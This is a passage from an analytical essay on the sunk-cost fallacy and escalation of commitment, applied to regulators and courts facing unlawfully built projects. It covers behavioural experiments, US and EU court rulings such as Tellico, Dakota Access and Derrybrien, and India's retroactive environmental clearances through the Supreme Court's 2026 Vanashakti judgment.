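Training in economics seems to do little to reduce the sunk cost effect. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to 61 economics students who had learned about sunk costs that term. Twenty of them chose the more expensive trip, compared with 22 of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics. Roth and colleagues found that economic training gave no significant protection across the whole literature, though only three of their samples were of trained people who were not students. So better training for officials may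 not fix even the part of the problem that is a fallacy.

### What makes stopping easier

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared six ways of getting people to respond to bad results. Three of them worked best:

- setting minimum targets in advance, with a change of policy if the project missed them
- telling people that others would judge how they made the decision
- making failure less threatening to them.

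Asking people to write out the advantages and disadvantages of each option did not help much. Pala, Vriens and Vennix report in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment* that people committed more when told that others would judge them on how their first investment turned out. This result fits Staw's idea of self-justification better than the replications do. People who expect blame for a bad outcome have a reason to keep the project going until it succeeds, whereas people who are judged on their process can admit that a reasonable decision turned out badly.

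A regulator could set a target in advance by writing into a permit, before construction, the level of measured pollution at which the plant must close. It could also audit how officials reached their decisions, and not mark them down whenever a project they approved goes wrong. But participants in an experiment lose almost nothing by keeping to a target, whereas a regulator would be tempted to relent, so the target would need some legal force.

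Pala and colleagues also describe experiments by Boulding and colleagues (1997) on managers with failing new products. Giving the managers better information did not reduce escalation, because they distorted it to fit what they had already decided. Setting a stopping rule beforehand did reduce escalation, as did handing the decision to somebody else.

Information may help people invest less in a failing course. In Pala and colleagues' own experiment, students who had backed a supermarket's discount strategy learned that it was failing and then decided how much of €1 million to invest in it. Those given no help invested about €624,000 on average, down from €774,000 before the bad news. Those who also saw a diagram of how the important factors affected one another invested €433,000. Those who saw a plain list of the factors instead invested €489,000, though their difference from the group without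 help could more easily be due to chance.

### Would a regulator behave like this?

People can also be swayed by sunk costs that somebody else paid, as Olivola (2018) found in *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect*, which covers eight experiments with 6,076 participants. The effect may therefore extend to a regulator deciding on a finished factory, who usually did not pay for it. In one of the experiments, described in APS's *How Other People's Investments Can Elicit the Sunk-Cost Fallacy*, people said whether they would go on eating a cake that they, a friend, a colleague or a stranger had bought. The effect appeared when someone else had bought the cake, with no clear sign that closeness to the buyer mattered. In the preprint on real effort, participants similarly persisted more after a partner had done the work.

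Agencies also make investments. Their staff may spend years on an application and negotiate dozens of conditions, and Petrov and colleagues' results suggest that time already spent can influence people's decisions as money does. If an agency has let a plant operate while it considered the application, refusal could hurt its reputation because people may ask why it waited. These are plausible reasons to expect some escalation, but they are extrapolated from experiments on students and online workers.

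Few experiments have tested people who hold public office. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues compared 382 serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with 4,415 citizens. Two of the researchers explain the task in Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018). Participants decided whether to extend a government loan programme for small businesses, and put in more money, after it had failed to recover its original investment. Some were told that the programme was $50 million short and others that it was $200 million short. The politicians voted to extend it far more often than the citizens did, and the larger loss did not make them less likely to do so.

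This is weaker evidence of a fallacy than it looks, because every participant saw a programme that had lost money. The politicians may simply have liked loan programmes more, or had more faith in government's ability to fix them. *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (Renshon, 2015) used real money with political and military leaders, but it studied how threats to their status affect escalation. None of these experiments tested regulators, planning inspectors or judges.

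The questionnaire experiments also leave out removal costs, such as the jobs lost when a company cancels an aircraft. Those costs can justify keeping a real factory, so we can't tell from an approval alone whether the official made a mistake. We would have to compare projects with the same future costs and benefits but different amounts already spent, and such pairs almost never occur in real cases.

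An independent authority deciding whether to approve a building retroactively has one advantage over Staw's students, because the developer made the original decision to build. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989) found some support, in a working organisation, for giving the later decision to someone who had not made the first one. The authority loses this advantage if it approved an earlier stage itself. An AI company deciding whether to withdraw its own model also lacks it, so the experiments on personal responsibility apply much more directly to the company.

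## Court rulings on projects already built in the United States and Europe

Judges seldom help approve the projects they rule on, and they have to explain their decisions in writing. Their rulings are therefore good evidence of what persuades people to leave an unlawful project in place.

Most of the American rulings concern the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970. The law requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. An agency writes a short environmental assessment and, if the effects could be significant, a longer environmental impact statement. It may still approve a harmful project. A judge who finds the study inadequate can send it back to the agency, cancel the approval in the meantime or order work to stop, but cannot require the agency to reach a different decision.

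### The reactor near Detroit

Before NEPA existed, the Supreme Court heard the argument that nobody refuses a finished project. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission gave a private company a provisional permit to build a new type of nuclear reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit, although its expert committee on reactor safety had not vouched for the design. The company needed a separate licence to run the reactor. Three labour unions sued, arguing that the Commission had to make a definite finding of safety before construction, not just before operation.

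The unions lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961). Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, noted that reactor designs were changing fast and that the builders might solve some of the problems during construction. The unions feared that the Commission would later be unable to ignore such an enormous investment, but Brennan replied that the Commission had no authority to take the investment into account. He wrote that the company "proceeds with construction at its own risk" and might never get a licence. Industry witnesses had complained to Congress about this risk in 1954, and Congress had left the bill unchanged.

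Justice William Douglas wrote in dissent that once millions have been invested, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He attributed this only partly to the wish to save the investment, adding that "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" Brennan had no real answer to that, because commissioners can leave the company's money out of their reasons and still fear the embarrassment of having allowed a reactor that sits idle.

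The Commission licensed the reactor, Fermi 1, in 1963. In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the coolant and part of the fuel melted, though no dangerous amount of radiation escaped. The reactor ran again from 1970 and closed for good in 1972, when the Commission declined to renew its licence. Douglas had predicted that the Commission would license the finished reactor, but neither the licence nor the accident proves him right. We don't know that the Commission would have refused to license the same reactor before it was built, and authorities did keep some other finished nuclear plants from operating.

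### A dam stopped when it was nearly finished

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, began building the Tellico Dam in 1967. In 1973 a biologist discovered a three-inch fish, the snail darter, in the stretch of river that the dam would flood. Four months later Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, which, unlike NEPA, bars federal agencies from actions that would jeopardise a species on the government's list. The government listed the snail darter in 1975, when the dam was 70% to 80% complete, and the Authority kept building.

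The trial judge agreed that the dam would probably wipe out the fish but refused to stop the project. He said about $53 million of the $78 million already spent would be lost. He also thought it would be absurd if a fish discovered the day before a reservoir was due to fill could halt a finished dam.

The $53 million was a sunk cost, so the loss from stopping was the value of the electricity, recreation and flood control the reservoir would provide, minus the cost of completing it.

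In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Tennessee Valley Authority could not complete the Tellico Dam. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had put endangered species first whatever the cost, with no exception for projects already under way, and that it was up to Congress to change the law if it was unreasonable.

Within months, Congress created a committee of senior officials who could grant exemptions. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused one for Tellico. Charles Schultze, an economist on the committee, had compared the cost of finishing the dam with its total benefits and concluded that it wasn't worth finishing, even though the project was about 95% complete. The dam's supporters then attached an exemption to a spending bill, President Carter signed it in September, and the Authority closed the gates in November. The snail darter survived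 in other rivers, including some where biologists had moved it and several where they later found it. The government took it off the list of threatened and endangered species in 2022.

Tellico therefore illustrates political weight, or the sunk-cost fallacy, better than it illustrates removal cost. By Schultze's figures, an official who ignored the money already spent would have left the dam unfinished.

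### Stopping the work early

Courts can avoid disputes over finished projects by issuing a preliminary injunction, which stops work until the case is decided. In the 1980s Maine wanted to build a six-berth cargo terminal on Sears Island, an uninhabited island of 940 acres opposite an existing port. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, argued that the impact statement exaggerated the need for the terminal and neglected the option of a smaller one. Three federal environmental agencies broadly agreed. An estimate that the builders would clear 50 acres of wild land had already proved wrong, because they would have to clear 124. The Sierra Club asked for a preliminary injunction, but the trial judge refused, reasoning that Maine could remove the causeway to the island if it lost.

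On appeal in *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), Stephen Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court, thought that the lower-court judge had overlooked the most important harm. NEPA controls only how officials decide, so if the Sierra Club won two years later, the court could order a new study but not a new decision. By then, suppliers, workers, local officials and new businesses on the island would have become attached to the project, and changing course would cost more. The new study would therefore be less likely to change anyone's mind than the same study done at the start. The court couldn't undo that harm, even if Maine could remove the whole causeway.

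Breyer mentioned a "human psychological instinct not to tear down projects once they are built", but new interest groups and rising costs would be enough for his argument without it, as the economic models also predict.

He sent the case back without saying how it should be decided. Two months later the trial court halted the project, according to ELR's case summary, *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989). By June 1990 the court had found that two of its three conditions for lifting the order were met (ELR, *Sierra Club v. Marsh*, 1990). Maine gave up the cargo terminal in 1996. Other factors may have contributed to that decision, but the state did not have to close a working port to drop the plan.

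Early injunctions have since become harder to get. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Navy was training with sonar off California before it had finished an impact statement, and lower courts had imposed limits to protect marine mammals. The Supreme Court struck down the two limits the Navy had challenged. The appeals court had required only a possibility of irreparable harm, but the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show that such harm is likely. The plaintiff must also be likely to win the case, and the court must weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. In a separate opinion, Breyer repeated his argument about uninformed decisions but agreed that the lower courts had not justified those two limits.

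*Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) concerned a weedkiller-resistant alfalfa that the agriculture department had approved without preparing an environmental impact statement. Farmers had already planted about 220,000 acres of it. A trial judge cancelled the approval and banned most new planting, but let farmers keep what they had sown. The Supreme Court overturned the ban. It held that a plaintiff seeking a permanent injunction in an environmental case must pass the usual four-part test. It added that judges should not issue an injunction if a milder remedy, such as cancelling the approval, would be enough. The department finished its impact statement in December 2010 and approved the crop again, without restrictions, the next month.

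*Winter* and *Monsanto* make Breyer's reasoning harder to use, though they don't forbid it. A group opposing a half-built project often can't show that physical damage is likely, partly because the missing study was supposed to reveal how likely it is.

### When judges leave an unlawful permit in force

Cancelling an unlawful permit (vacatur) is the normal remedy in the United States. The alternative, remand without vacatur, depends on a test that the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, set out in *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993). Judges weigh two things:

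- how serious the agency's error is, and so how much doubt there is that it chose correctly
- how much disruption cancelling the permit would cause, given that the agency may later grant it again.

Neither side has to win on both, and whoever wants to keep the permit has to justify keeping it.

In *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers*, Boasberg (2020) describes how another judge applied the test in 2019 to a power line in Virginia. The Army Corps of Engineers had permitted the line without the required impact statement, and the utility had already put up 17 steel towers. The judge thought the error serious enough to justify cancelling the permit, but he let it stand. Cancelling it might have left hundreds of thousands of people with an unreliable power supply, and he considered it unjust to make them suffer for a mistake that wasn't theirs. Taking down the towers and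 37.8 miles of cable would also have been a massive waste if the Corps later approved the line again.

These arguments are mostly about future losses rather than sunk costs. In the factory example from the economic models, demolishing the plant and rebuilding it after a second approval would waste 40 on removal and another 60 on construction, for a total of 100. A judge who expects the agency to approve the project again has good reason to avoid that waste.

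The problem, as in the economic models, is that the developer partly controls how much disruption there will be. In a 2017 ruling earlier in the same litigation, Boasberg warned that companies might put "as many resources as early as possible" into a challenged project and then point to those resources in court. This objection is weaker when the losses fall on people who had no say, such as the households in Virginia, though a developer can also arrange for the losses to fall that way.

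Boasberg and the parties knew of only two cases in which a court had left an approval in force despite a missing or defective impact statement. One concerned the Virginia power line, which had already been built. The other concerned a uranium site in South Dakota, where cancelling the licence would have made little difference because a state rule already barred construction.

That count leaves out approvals with lesser errors, including one that Boasberg himself left in force in 2017, so remand without vacatur may be less rare than it looks. The count also comes without a total number of cases or a figure for how many of the projects already existed when the court ruled.

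We can't tell from court rulings what share of unlawful projects survive, because litigated cases are a selected sample. Suing is expensive, some disputes settle, and plaintiffs who expect a judge to protect an existing project may not sue or may ask for less. In a recent dispute over offshore oil leases, described by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the plaintiffs had won but did not ask the court to cancel the whole sale. They wanted the leases to stay in place, with a ban on surveys and work that disturbed the seabed until the agency redid its study. Counting only the cases where a court refused to cancel a project leaves out plaintiffs like these. On the other hand, the cases that reach judgment are often unusually large and bitter, and the pressure to keep smaller projects may be weaker.

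### The Dakota Access Pipeline

The developer of the Dakota Access Pipeline has lost repeatedly in court but kept operating it. The pipeline carries crude oil 1,174 miles from North Dakota to Illinois and passes under Lake Oahe, the source of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe's drinking water. The company needed an easement (a right to use someone else's land) from the Army Corps of Engineers to cross federal land there.

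Standing Rock sued in 2016, before the company had built the crossing. Tribes made two early requests to block the project under historic preservation and religious freedom laws, and Judge James Boasberg refused both. The Corps paused to reconsider its duties under NEPA, but after the change of president in January 2017 it granted the easement without a full impact statement. Oil began flowing that year.

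Boasberg ruled on the environmental study only after that. He found three gaps in it but left the easement in force because he thought the Corps could probably fill them. By March 2020 he had concluded that the Corps couldn't, and he ordered a full impact statement.

The tribes' experts had warned that the leak detectors might miss a leak of less than 1% of the flow, so about 6,000 barrels a day could escape without setting off an alarm. They had also objected that the Corps relied on average safety figures for the industry, although the operator had reported 276 incidents between 2006 and 2016. The D.C. Circuit (2021) cited several examples, including a slow leak in which the same operator spilled 8,600 barrels over 12 days. When Boasberg's court asked why the Corps had not studied an undetected slow leak, the Corps answered that "there was no particular reason".

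In July 2020 Boasberg cancelled the easement and ordered the company to empty the pipeline by 5 August. The company had told him that a shutdown could cost it $643 million in the second half of 2020 and $1.4 billion in 2021. It also estimated that oil producers would have to close between 3,460 and 5,400 wells. North Dakota estimated 1.6 jobs per well, so closing that many would eliminate roughly 5,500 to 8,600 jobs.

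Boasberg accepted that a shutdown would do real damage but ordered one for several reasons. The Corps expected to finish the impact statement in about 13 months, and he thought that neither it nor the company would hurry if the oil kept flowing. A spill could happen at any time. The company had carried on during a lawsuit, knowing the risk. He also wrote that the law's "action-forcing purpose loses its bite" if developers can build first and study the effects later.

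He also separated shutting the pipeline from removing it. The Corps had warned that digging it up would cause waste and disturbance, but he ordered the company only to stop the oil, which could flow again after a second approval. This answers the argument about waste well. He was less convincing about who would bear the loss. He treated the disruption as a problem for the company and the oil industry, which had both relied on the pipeline during the litigation, but the workers at the wells had presumably not chosen to take a risk on an easement. He pointed out, though, that the pandemic had already closed thousands of wells, so the shutdown would probably have eliminated fewer jobs than the estimates implied.

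An appeals panel suspended the shutdown on the day of the deadline, so the oil never stopped flowing. In January 2021 the D.C. Circuit agreed that the Corps had to prepare an impact statement and that Boasberg could cancel the easement, but it overturned the shutdown order. Under *Monsanto*, he could not order the pipeline to close without applying the four-part test for an injunction, which he had not done.

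When a court cancels a construction permit, the builder normally has to stop building. An easement only lets the pipe lie on federal land, so without one the pipeline became an encroachment, and the Corps, as the landowner's representative, had to decide what to do about it. The D.C. Circuit said it expected the Corps to decide promptly. The Corps let the oil keep flowing. In May 2021 Boasberg applied the four-part test and refused to close the pipeline, finding that the tribes had not shown that irreparable harm was likely. Standing Rock sued again in late 2024, arguing that the pipeline couldn't operate without an easement. It lost because the judge left that decision to the Corps, News From The States reported.

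The study was expected to take 13 months but was not finished until the end of 2025. In May 2026, more than six years after Boasberg ordered the study, the Corps approved a new 25-year easement. By then the pipeline had run under the lake without an easement for almost six years. Mindock (2026), in *A decade on, Standing Rock Sioux Tribe sues to shut down Dakota*, reports that the latest approvals also raised the pipeline's capacity from 570,000 barrels a day to 1.1 million. If the detectors still miss leaks of 1%, about 11,000 barrels a day could now escape unnoticed.

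On 9 October 2026 Standing Rock filed another lawsuit to shut the pipeline down, according to KFGO's *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe files lawsuit to shut down Dakota Access Pipeline* (2026). The tribe argues that the new review underestimates the chance of a rupture and overestimates how well the operator could contain one.

Boasberg's prediction about delay was largely right, although other things may also have slowed the study. It is much less clear whether the Corps would have refused the crossing in 2016, because it was willing to approve it then, too.

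### What the Supreme Court said about vacatur in 2025

The law is now less favourable to the new lawsuit. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), recorded in the Climate Litigation Database, concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil to the national network. The D.C. Circuit had found the impact statement inadequate because it neglected the effects of more drilling and refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment 8–0. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) explains that judges must now give agencies substantial deference, and that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects outside its control. Courts will therefore probably find fewer violations.

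Justice Brett Kavanaugh also wrote that a flawed impact statement does not necessarily require a court to cancel the approval, unless there is reason to believe that a better statement might lead the agency to refuse the project. The law firm Fredrikson thought this might become the most influential part of the ruling. Industry lawyers writing for Bloomberg Law welcomed it, and said that cancelling an approval typically delays a project by three years, including further litigation.

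In 2021 the D.C. Circuit had rejected much the same test. The company argued that the Corps would probably approve the crossing again, but the judges said the question was whether the Corps could justify skipping the impact statement. Otherwise an agency confident of its final answer would have little reason to wait for a study, and could build first and review later.

The judges in 2021 had the better argument, at least for projects already in operation. An agency is less likely to refuse a pipeline once it exists, so if judges leave a permit in place because the agency is unlikely to refuse the project, the developer has improved its legal position by building.

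But *Seven County* may not go that far. Kavanaugh was writing about a flawed impact statement, whereas the Corps had prepared none for Dakota Access. The Court also did not need his remark to decide the case, because it found nothing wrong with the railway's statement. Lower courts could reasonably keep the stricter rule for agencies that skip the study.

### The Derrybrien wind farm

The European Union's Court of Justice can fine a country that fails to act on an unlawful project. It fined Ireland over a wind farm of 70 turbines at Derrybrien, on a peat-covered mountain in County Galway. Irish authorities had permitted the project without a proper environmental impact assessment. In October 2003, during construction, part of the hillside gave way, and peat poured into a river and killed about 50,000 fish. The operator, a subsidiary of the mostly state-owned power company ESB, finished the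 wind farm and ran it from 2006.

In *Commission v Ireland* (case C-215/06, 2008), the Court of Justice ruled that Ireland had broken EU law at Derrybrien and in its planning system generally. Irish councils could grant "retention permission" to projects already built, even when the circumstances were not exceptional. The judges thought that developers who expected this permission would have less reason to check beforehand whether they needed an assessment. They allowed retroactive approval only in exceptional cases, and only if it did not let anyone get around the rules. Judge Mole applied this test to the Elton glassworks the following year.

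Ireland tightened its law in 2010, but still nobody carried out the assessment at Derrybrien. The government argued that the permits were final because the deadline for challenging them had passed. In the second case, C-261/18, the Court of Justice ruled in November 2019 that a missed deadline did not make an unassessed project lawful. Ireland had to do whatever it could to remedy the failure to assess the project, which might include suspending or revoking the permits. The court fined Ireland €5 million, plus €15,000 for every day until it complied.

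ESB applied for retroactive permission in 2020. Ireland's planning board refused it in February 2022, and ESB then announced that it would close and dismantle the wind farm. At €15,000 a day, the penalty would have reached about €12 million by the refusal, on top of the €5 million.

This refusal is surprising under the economic models, because the turbines were producing clean electricity, removing them would cost money, and closing them could not reverse the landslide. Derrybrien shows that an authority can still refuse such a project. The daily fine probably helped by making inaction expensive, but the state had to pay it, so it would not have directly affected a private developer.

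The case is less impressive as a deterrent. The refusal came more than thirteen years after the first judgment. By then the wind farm had run for about sixteen years, and turbines typically last 20 to 25. A developer who expected the same treatment might well decide to build before the review was finished.

The Court of Justice sometimes accepts disruption as a reason to delay cancelling an approval. In July 2019 it ruled that Belgium should have carried out an environmental assessment before extending the lives of two old nuclear reactors at Doel, near Antwerp. But it allowed Belgian judges to keep the extension in force temporarily if cancelling it would create a genuine and serious threat to the electricity supply that nothing else could avert. Belgium's Constitutional Court annulled the extension in March 2020 but let it remain in effect until the end of 2022 at the latest. The reactors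 could keep running, but the government had until then to complete the assessment.

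## India's retroactive environmental clearances, 2006 to 2026

India has required environmental clearance before construction since 1994, but for most of that time its government has also allowed projects to get it afterwards. The environment ministry kept extending the first deadline, and in May 2002 it issued a circular that let factories already in production apply late. Its September 2006 rules use the word "prior" throughout and bar any building or land preparation before clearance, except to secure the site.

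Anyone who built without clearance could go to prison for up to five years or be fined up to ₹100,000. Since 2024 the main sanction has been a civil penalty of up to ₹1.5 million, plus ₹100,000 a day for companies that continue the violation. But neither the Environment (Protection) Act of 1986 nor the 2006 rules specified what should happen to a project built without clearance. In *Vanashakti v. Union of India* (2026), the Supreme Court of India attributed much of the later controversy to this omission.

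The ministry first dealt with violators through office memoranda, which are instructions to officials, in 2010, 2012 and 2013. Under the 2010 memorandum, as Dinesh and Kohli (2017) describe it in *From Prior to Post*, the violator promised in writing not to repeat the violation, the state government was supposed to start legal action, and the application went ahead. In 2014 a high court objected that such a promise forced companies to incriminate themselves. A year later the National Green Tribunal, a specialist environmental court, cancelled the 2012 and 2013 memoranda because officials cannot change binding rules by memorandum. It warned that "repetitive condonation" would encourage people to break the law again.

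### The window of 2017

On 14 March 2017 the ministry tried again to allow retroactive clearances, this time through a notification, which has the same legal rank as the 2006 rules. It had published a draft and considered objections, and it laid the final version before parliament. Only projects already in violation on 14 March qualified, and they had six months to apply. An approved laboratory had to assess the damage, and the violator had to pay compensation and carry out a repair plan.

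Dinesh and Kohli counted 207 applications on the ministry's website in the first three months. Of these, 142 were for mining and 40 for buildings and townships. The state of Tamil Nadu accounted for 137 of the applications. At least 34 applicants had more than one project in violation, and Singareni Collieries, a state-backed coal company, had five.

Some of these applicants had a better excuse than others. In Tamil Nadu, 41 applications concerned mines that had needed no clearance until January 2016, when the ministry extended the requirement to mines smaller than five hectares. The owners still waited more than a year to apply. The owners of another 15 projects had already applied to the state authority, which removed the projects from its list because construction had begun.

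The number of successful applicants is harder to find. A ministry reply to the Lok Sabha (2017), the lower house of parliament, identified 53 mining projects as violation cases that July, far fewer than the 142 mining applications on the website. The Federal, citing an investigation of ministry documents, reported that the ministry cleared 112 projects under its "violation category" between June 2017 and June 2021. It said at least 55 of them received retroactive clearance, and at least 150 more projects had received terms of reference, which set out what their environmental studies must cover. Mongabay India describes all the 100-odd projects as retroactively cleared. The number of retroactive clearances in that period therefore probably lies between 55 and 112.

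The window also stayed open longer, and covered more projects, than the ministry had announced. When opponents challenged it in the Madras High Court, the government's lawyer promised that it would "clearly and certainly be only a one-time measure", and the court let it stand. In March 2018 the same court reopened it for 30 days. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change's *Consideration of Category B violation proposals at the State level* (2019) extended it to some projects that had applied before the window closed through the ordinary procedure rather than as violators. Officials had noticed only later that work on these projects had already started.

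### A route with no closing date

In May 2021 the National Green Tribunal heard a challenge to a building in Maharashtra that had received clearance after completion. It told the ministry to set a proper procedure for such cases. On 7 July the ministry issued another office memorandum, this time with no cut-off date and no deadline for applying, so even projects started the following year could qualify.

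Less than ten months earlier, the ministry had assured the Lok Sabha that its new draft rules did not provide for retroactive clearance in violation cases (Jishu 2020, *Draft EIA Notification 2020 Does Not Provide For Ex Post Facto Clearance*).

Under the 2021 memorandum, officials would close or demolish a project that could never have received clearance. Any other project had to stay shut until it obtained clearance, and its owner had to pay to repair the environmental damage. The penalty was 1% of the project's cost plus 0.25% of its turnover during the violation, and owners who reported their own violations paid half that amount.

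The factory in the economic models cost 60 to build. If it had a turnover of 100 before applying, the penalty under the memorandum would be 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85, or about 0.43 if the owner confessed. With even odds of being caught, only a fine above 80 would deter that owner. The repairs and the closure could cost much more than the penalty, but a developer could calculate the penalty in advance and budget for it.

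The number of projects that used this route is even less certain. Builders told the Supreme Court in 2025 that "hundreds of applications" from real estate and related industries were pending (Deshmane, 2026, *Real Estate Projects Worth Thousands Of Crores Faced Demolitions*). Industry estimates of the real estate projects at risk ranged from 60 to 300. In February 2025 a member of parliament asked which projects had been delayed by legal hurdles, particularly in violation cases. The minister's reply (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025, *Delays in Environmental Clearances*) gave a total of 301 court cases about environmental clearance generally, across three levels of court, but no number of projects.

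### Condemning the practice and keeping the plant

Meanwhile, in *Common Cause* (2017), the Supreme Court ruled on mining companies that had extracted minerals without clearance or in larger amounts than their clearance allowed. The judges called retroactive clearance "completely alien to environmental jurisprudence" and suspended the mines. But the companies could still apply for clearance, and could restart once they had received it and paid the full price of the minerals they had extracted illegally.

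*Alembic* (2020) concerned factories that had obtained clearance late under the 2002 circular. The judges struck down the circular but let the factories stay open and ordered each to pay ₹100 million. They thought it would be disproportionate to revoke the clearances years later, because the government had invited the factories to apply.

In *Electrosteel* (2021), the company had moved its steel plant away from the site covered by its clearance. The judges affirmed that the clearance requirement was not negotiable, but refused to close the plant, citing its workers and its contribution to the economy. They told the ministry to decide the company's late application. They also wrote that the 1986 Act did not prohibit retroactive clearance, and two rulings in 2022 relied on that remark.

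Some of these orders were more lenient than others. A mining company that has to pay the full price of its ore has also paid to dig it up, so it ends up worse off than if it had obeyed the law. A flat payment of ₹100 million might ruin a small factory but barely affect a large one. But none of the three owners permanently lost the plant or mine, and developers almost certainly noticed.

### The ban of May 2025 and its recall

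Vanashakti, an environmental group, challenged the 2021 memorandum, and the Supreme Court suspended it in January 2024. On 16 May 2025, Justices Abhay Oka and Ujjal Bhuyan struck down both the memorandum and the 2017 window. Oka wrote that even a one-time relaxation was illegal. He said the violators were companies, developers and public bodies that had knowingly broken the law, so they could not appeal to fairness. The court barred the government from ever issuing a similar scheme and required projects without clearance to stop and be demolished.

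Even this ruling left every existing clearance in place. Developers whose applications took too long to be approved before January 2024 therefore faced demolition for the same violations that others had already been cleared for.

The authorities were partly to blame for some of the delays. Deshmane describes Serene Developers, which applied in 2010 to build apartments in Pune, waited more than 17 months for an answer and then started building without one. The state pollution board filed a criminal complaint and fined it ₹90,000, on a project that cost more than ₹990 million. Regulators then withheld clearance for years, citing the complaint. Golden Realty, which built two towers of more than 30 storeys in Mumbai, is harder to sympathise with. It called its breach "only a technical violation" and pointed to about 200 former tenants who were waiting for new homes.

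The builders' association asked the court to reconsider, and on 18 November 2025 a three-judge panel recalled the ban by two votes to one. Chief Justice B.R. Gavai argued that Oka and Bhuyan had overlooked earlier rulings that bound them. He also listed projects that might have to be demolished, including 24 central government projects worth about ₹83 billion and 29 state projects worth about ₹112 billion. Together these were worth nearly ₹200 billion (₹20,000 crore, or a little over $2 billion), and they included a 962-bed hospital in Odisha, an airport in Karnataka and plants for treating industrial waste water.

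Gavai combined two arguments about these projects. The first was that "thousands of crores of rupees would go in waste", as Mongabay India quotes him. To the extent that this refers to money already spent, it is the sunk-cost fallacy. The second was that the ministry could approve projects of this kind, so demolishing them and rebuilding them after a proper review would cause more pollution than it prevented. This is a good argument about the harm of removing them, and very similar to the one that saved the power line in Virginia.

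But it supports a much narrower order than the one Gavai gave. The hospital and the airport needed only an exception for themselves, and Bhuyan pointed out in his dissent that the court could provide it by changing one paragraph of the May ruling. The recall instead set aside the whole ruling until a new hearing. In January 2026 the ministry resumed work on the pending applications, from private builders as well as public hospitals, but it could not give final approval until the court allowed it to. Gavai did not estimate what private projects would lose, and noted only that the effect on them "may be manifold".

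Bhuyan also observed that the environment ministry had not contested the ban. He thought the builders' association had no claim under either scheme, since its members had applied long after the 2017 window closed. He rejected the idea that penalties could replace prior review, because making the polluter pay is "only a principle of reparation".

### The judgment of July 2026

The case went to three other judges, who ruled unanimously on 29 July 2026. Justice Joymalya Bagchi wrote that the 2006 rules make prior clearance mandatory, and that a project built without it must ordinarily close or be demolished. He corrected *Electrosteel* on this point. The ministry may still amend its rules to create an exception, as long as the exception is narrow and serves a public interest beyond the violator's own.

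The 2017 window passed this test because it covered a fixed group of projects and had a deadline for applying. The 2021 memorandum failed it. Officials had no power to change the rules by memorandum, and without an end date, the scheme would always let developers skip prior clearance and pay later. Bagchi dismissed the payments as "flea-bite" compensation.

The Supreme Court of India then made these orders:

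- Clearances granted under either scheme stay valid unless someone challenges them individually.
- Authorities must finish processing all pending applications, and may reconsider those they had rejected only because of the earlier court orders.
- Nobody may file a new application under either scheme.
- The government may not create another scheme by administrative order, but it may do so by notification.
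- The court keeps its power under Article 142 of the constitution, which lets it do "complete justice" in a particular case, to allow retroactive clearance itself.

Bagchi gave two reasons for sparing the pending applications: two years of contradictory court orders, and the public value of hospitals, medical colleges, irrigation works and an airport. The first reason covers everyone who applied, but the second doesn't cover the private developers in the queue, who got the same protection. The Supreme Court Observer's *Vanashakti III restores rule and exception* calls the relief "more generous than the doctrine strictly allows", which seems right.

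### Is a closed amnesty really different?

In principle, a closed amnesty rewards only people who have already broken the law, while an open one offers the same terms to every future violator. A developer who starts building without clearance after a closed amnesty gains nothing from it. If everyone had believed that the 2017 window would be the last, it could have brought hundreds of unexamined mines and buildings under review without encouraging new ones.

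The 2017 window fits this description less well than the Supreme Court of India supposed. Bagchi relied partly on a central committee examining every case, but the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change handed the smaller category of projects back to the states in March 2018, a year after the window opened. He also faulted the 2021 memorandum for admitting any project of a permissible kind, whether or not it served the public. The terms of the 2017 window, as he set them out, did not require a project to serve the public either. The two schemes differ mainly in their dates and legal form.

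The ministry published its draft in May 2016, ten months before the cut-off, so a developer who read it could have started work in the meantime and still qualified.

More fundamentally, the promise of "one time" was never binding. Oka had held the government to the undertaking its lawyer gave in the Madras High Court. But in 2022 the Supreme Court had ruled that a statement by counsel cannot stop a ministry from amending its rules, and Bagchi accepted that view. The government can therefore announce another one-time window whenever enough valuable projects have built up, and it will have the same reasons as in 2017. Kydland and Prescott described this time-inconsistency in their flood-plain example.

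The factory example gives a rough idea of how firmly developers would have to believe the promise. Suppose again that the owner has a 50% chance of being caught. An owner caught before earning anything loses 100 if there is no new amnesty and the factory is demolished. If there is a new amnesty, the owner pays a penalty of about 1 and keeps a profit of 39. Building first is therefore profitable on average if the owner puts the chance of another amnesty above about 43%. Indian developers had seen the ministry offer some form of late clearance in 2010, 2012, 2013, 2017 and 2021, so a guess well above 43% would have been reasonable. The calculation also overstates the danger by treating demolition as certain without an amnesty, although Indian courts have had some unlawful apartment towers demolished.

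The 2026 judgment should lower that guess somewhat. A notification takes longer than a memorandum (ten months from draft to final text in 2017, compared with about six weeks in 2021) and gives opponents time to object. Bagchi also wrote that future amnesties should make officials personally liable when a public body builds without clearance for no good reason. That might matter a good deal, because many of the projects awaiting retroactive clearance belonged to governments.

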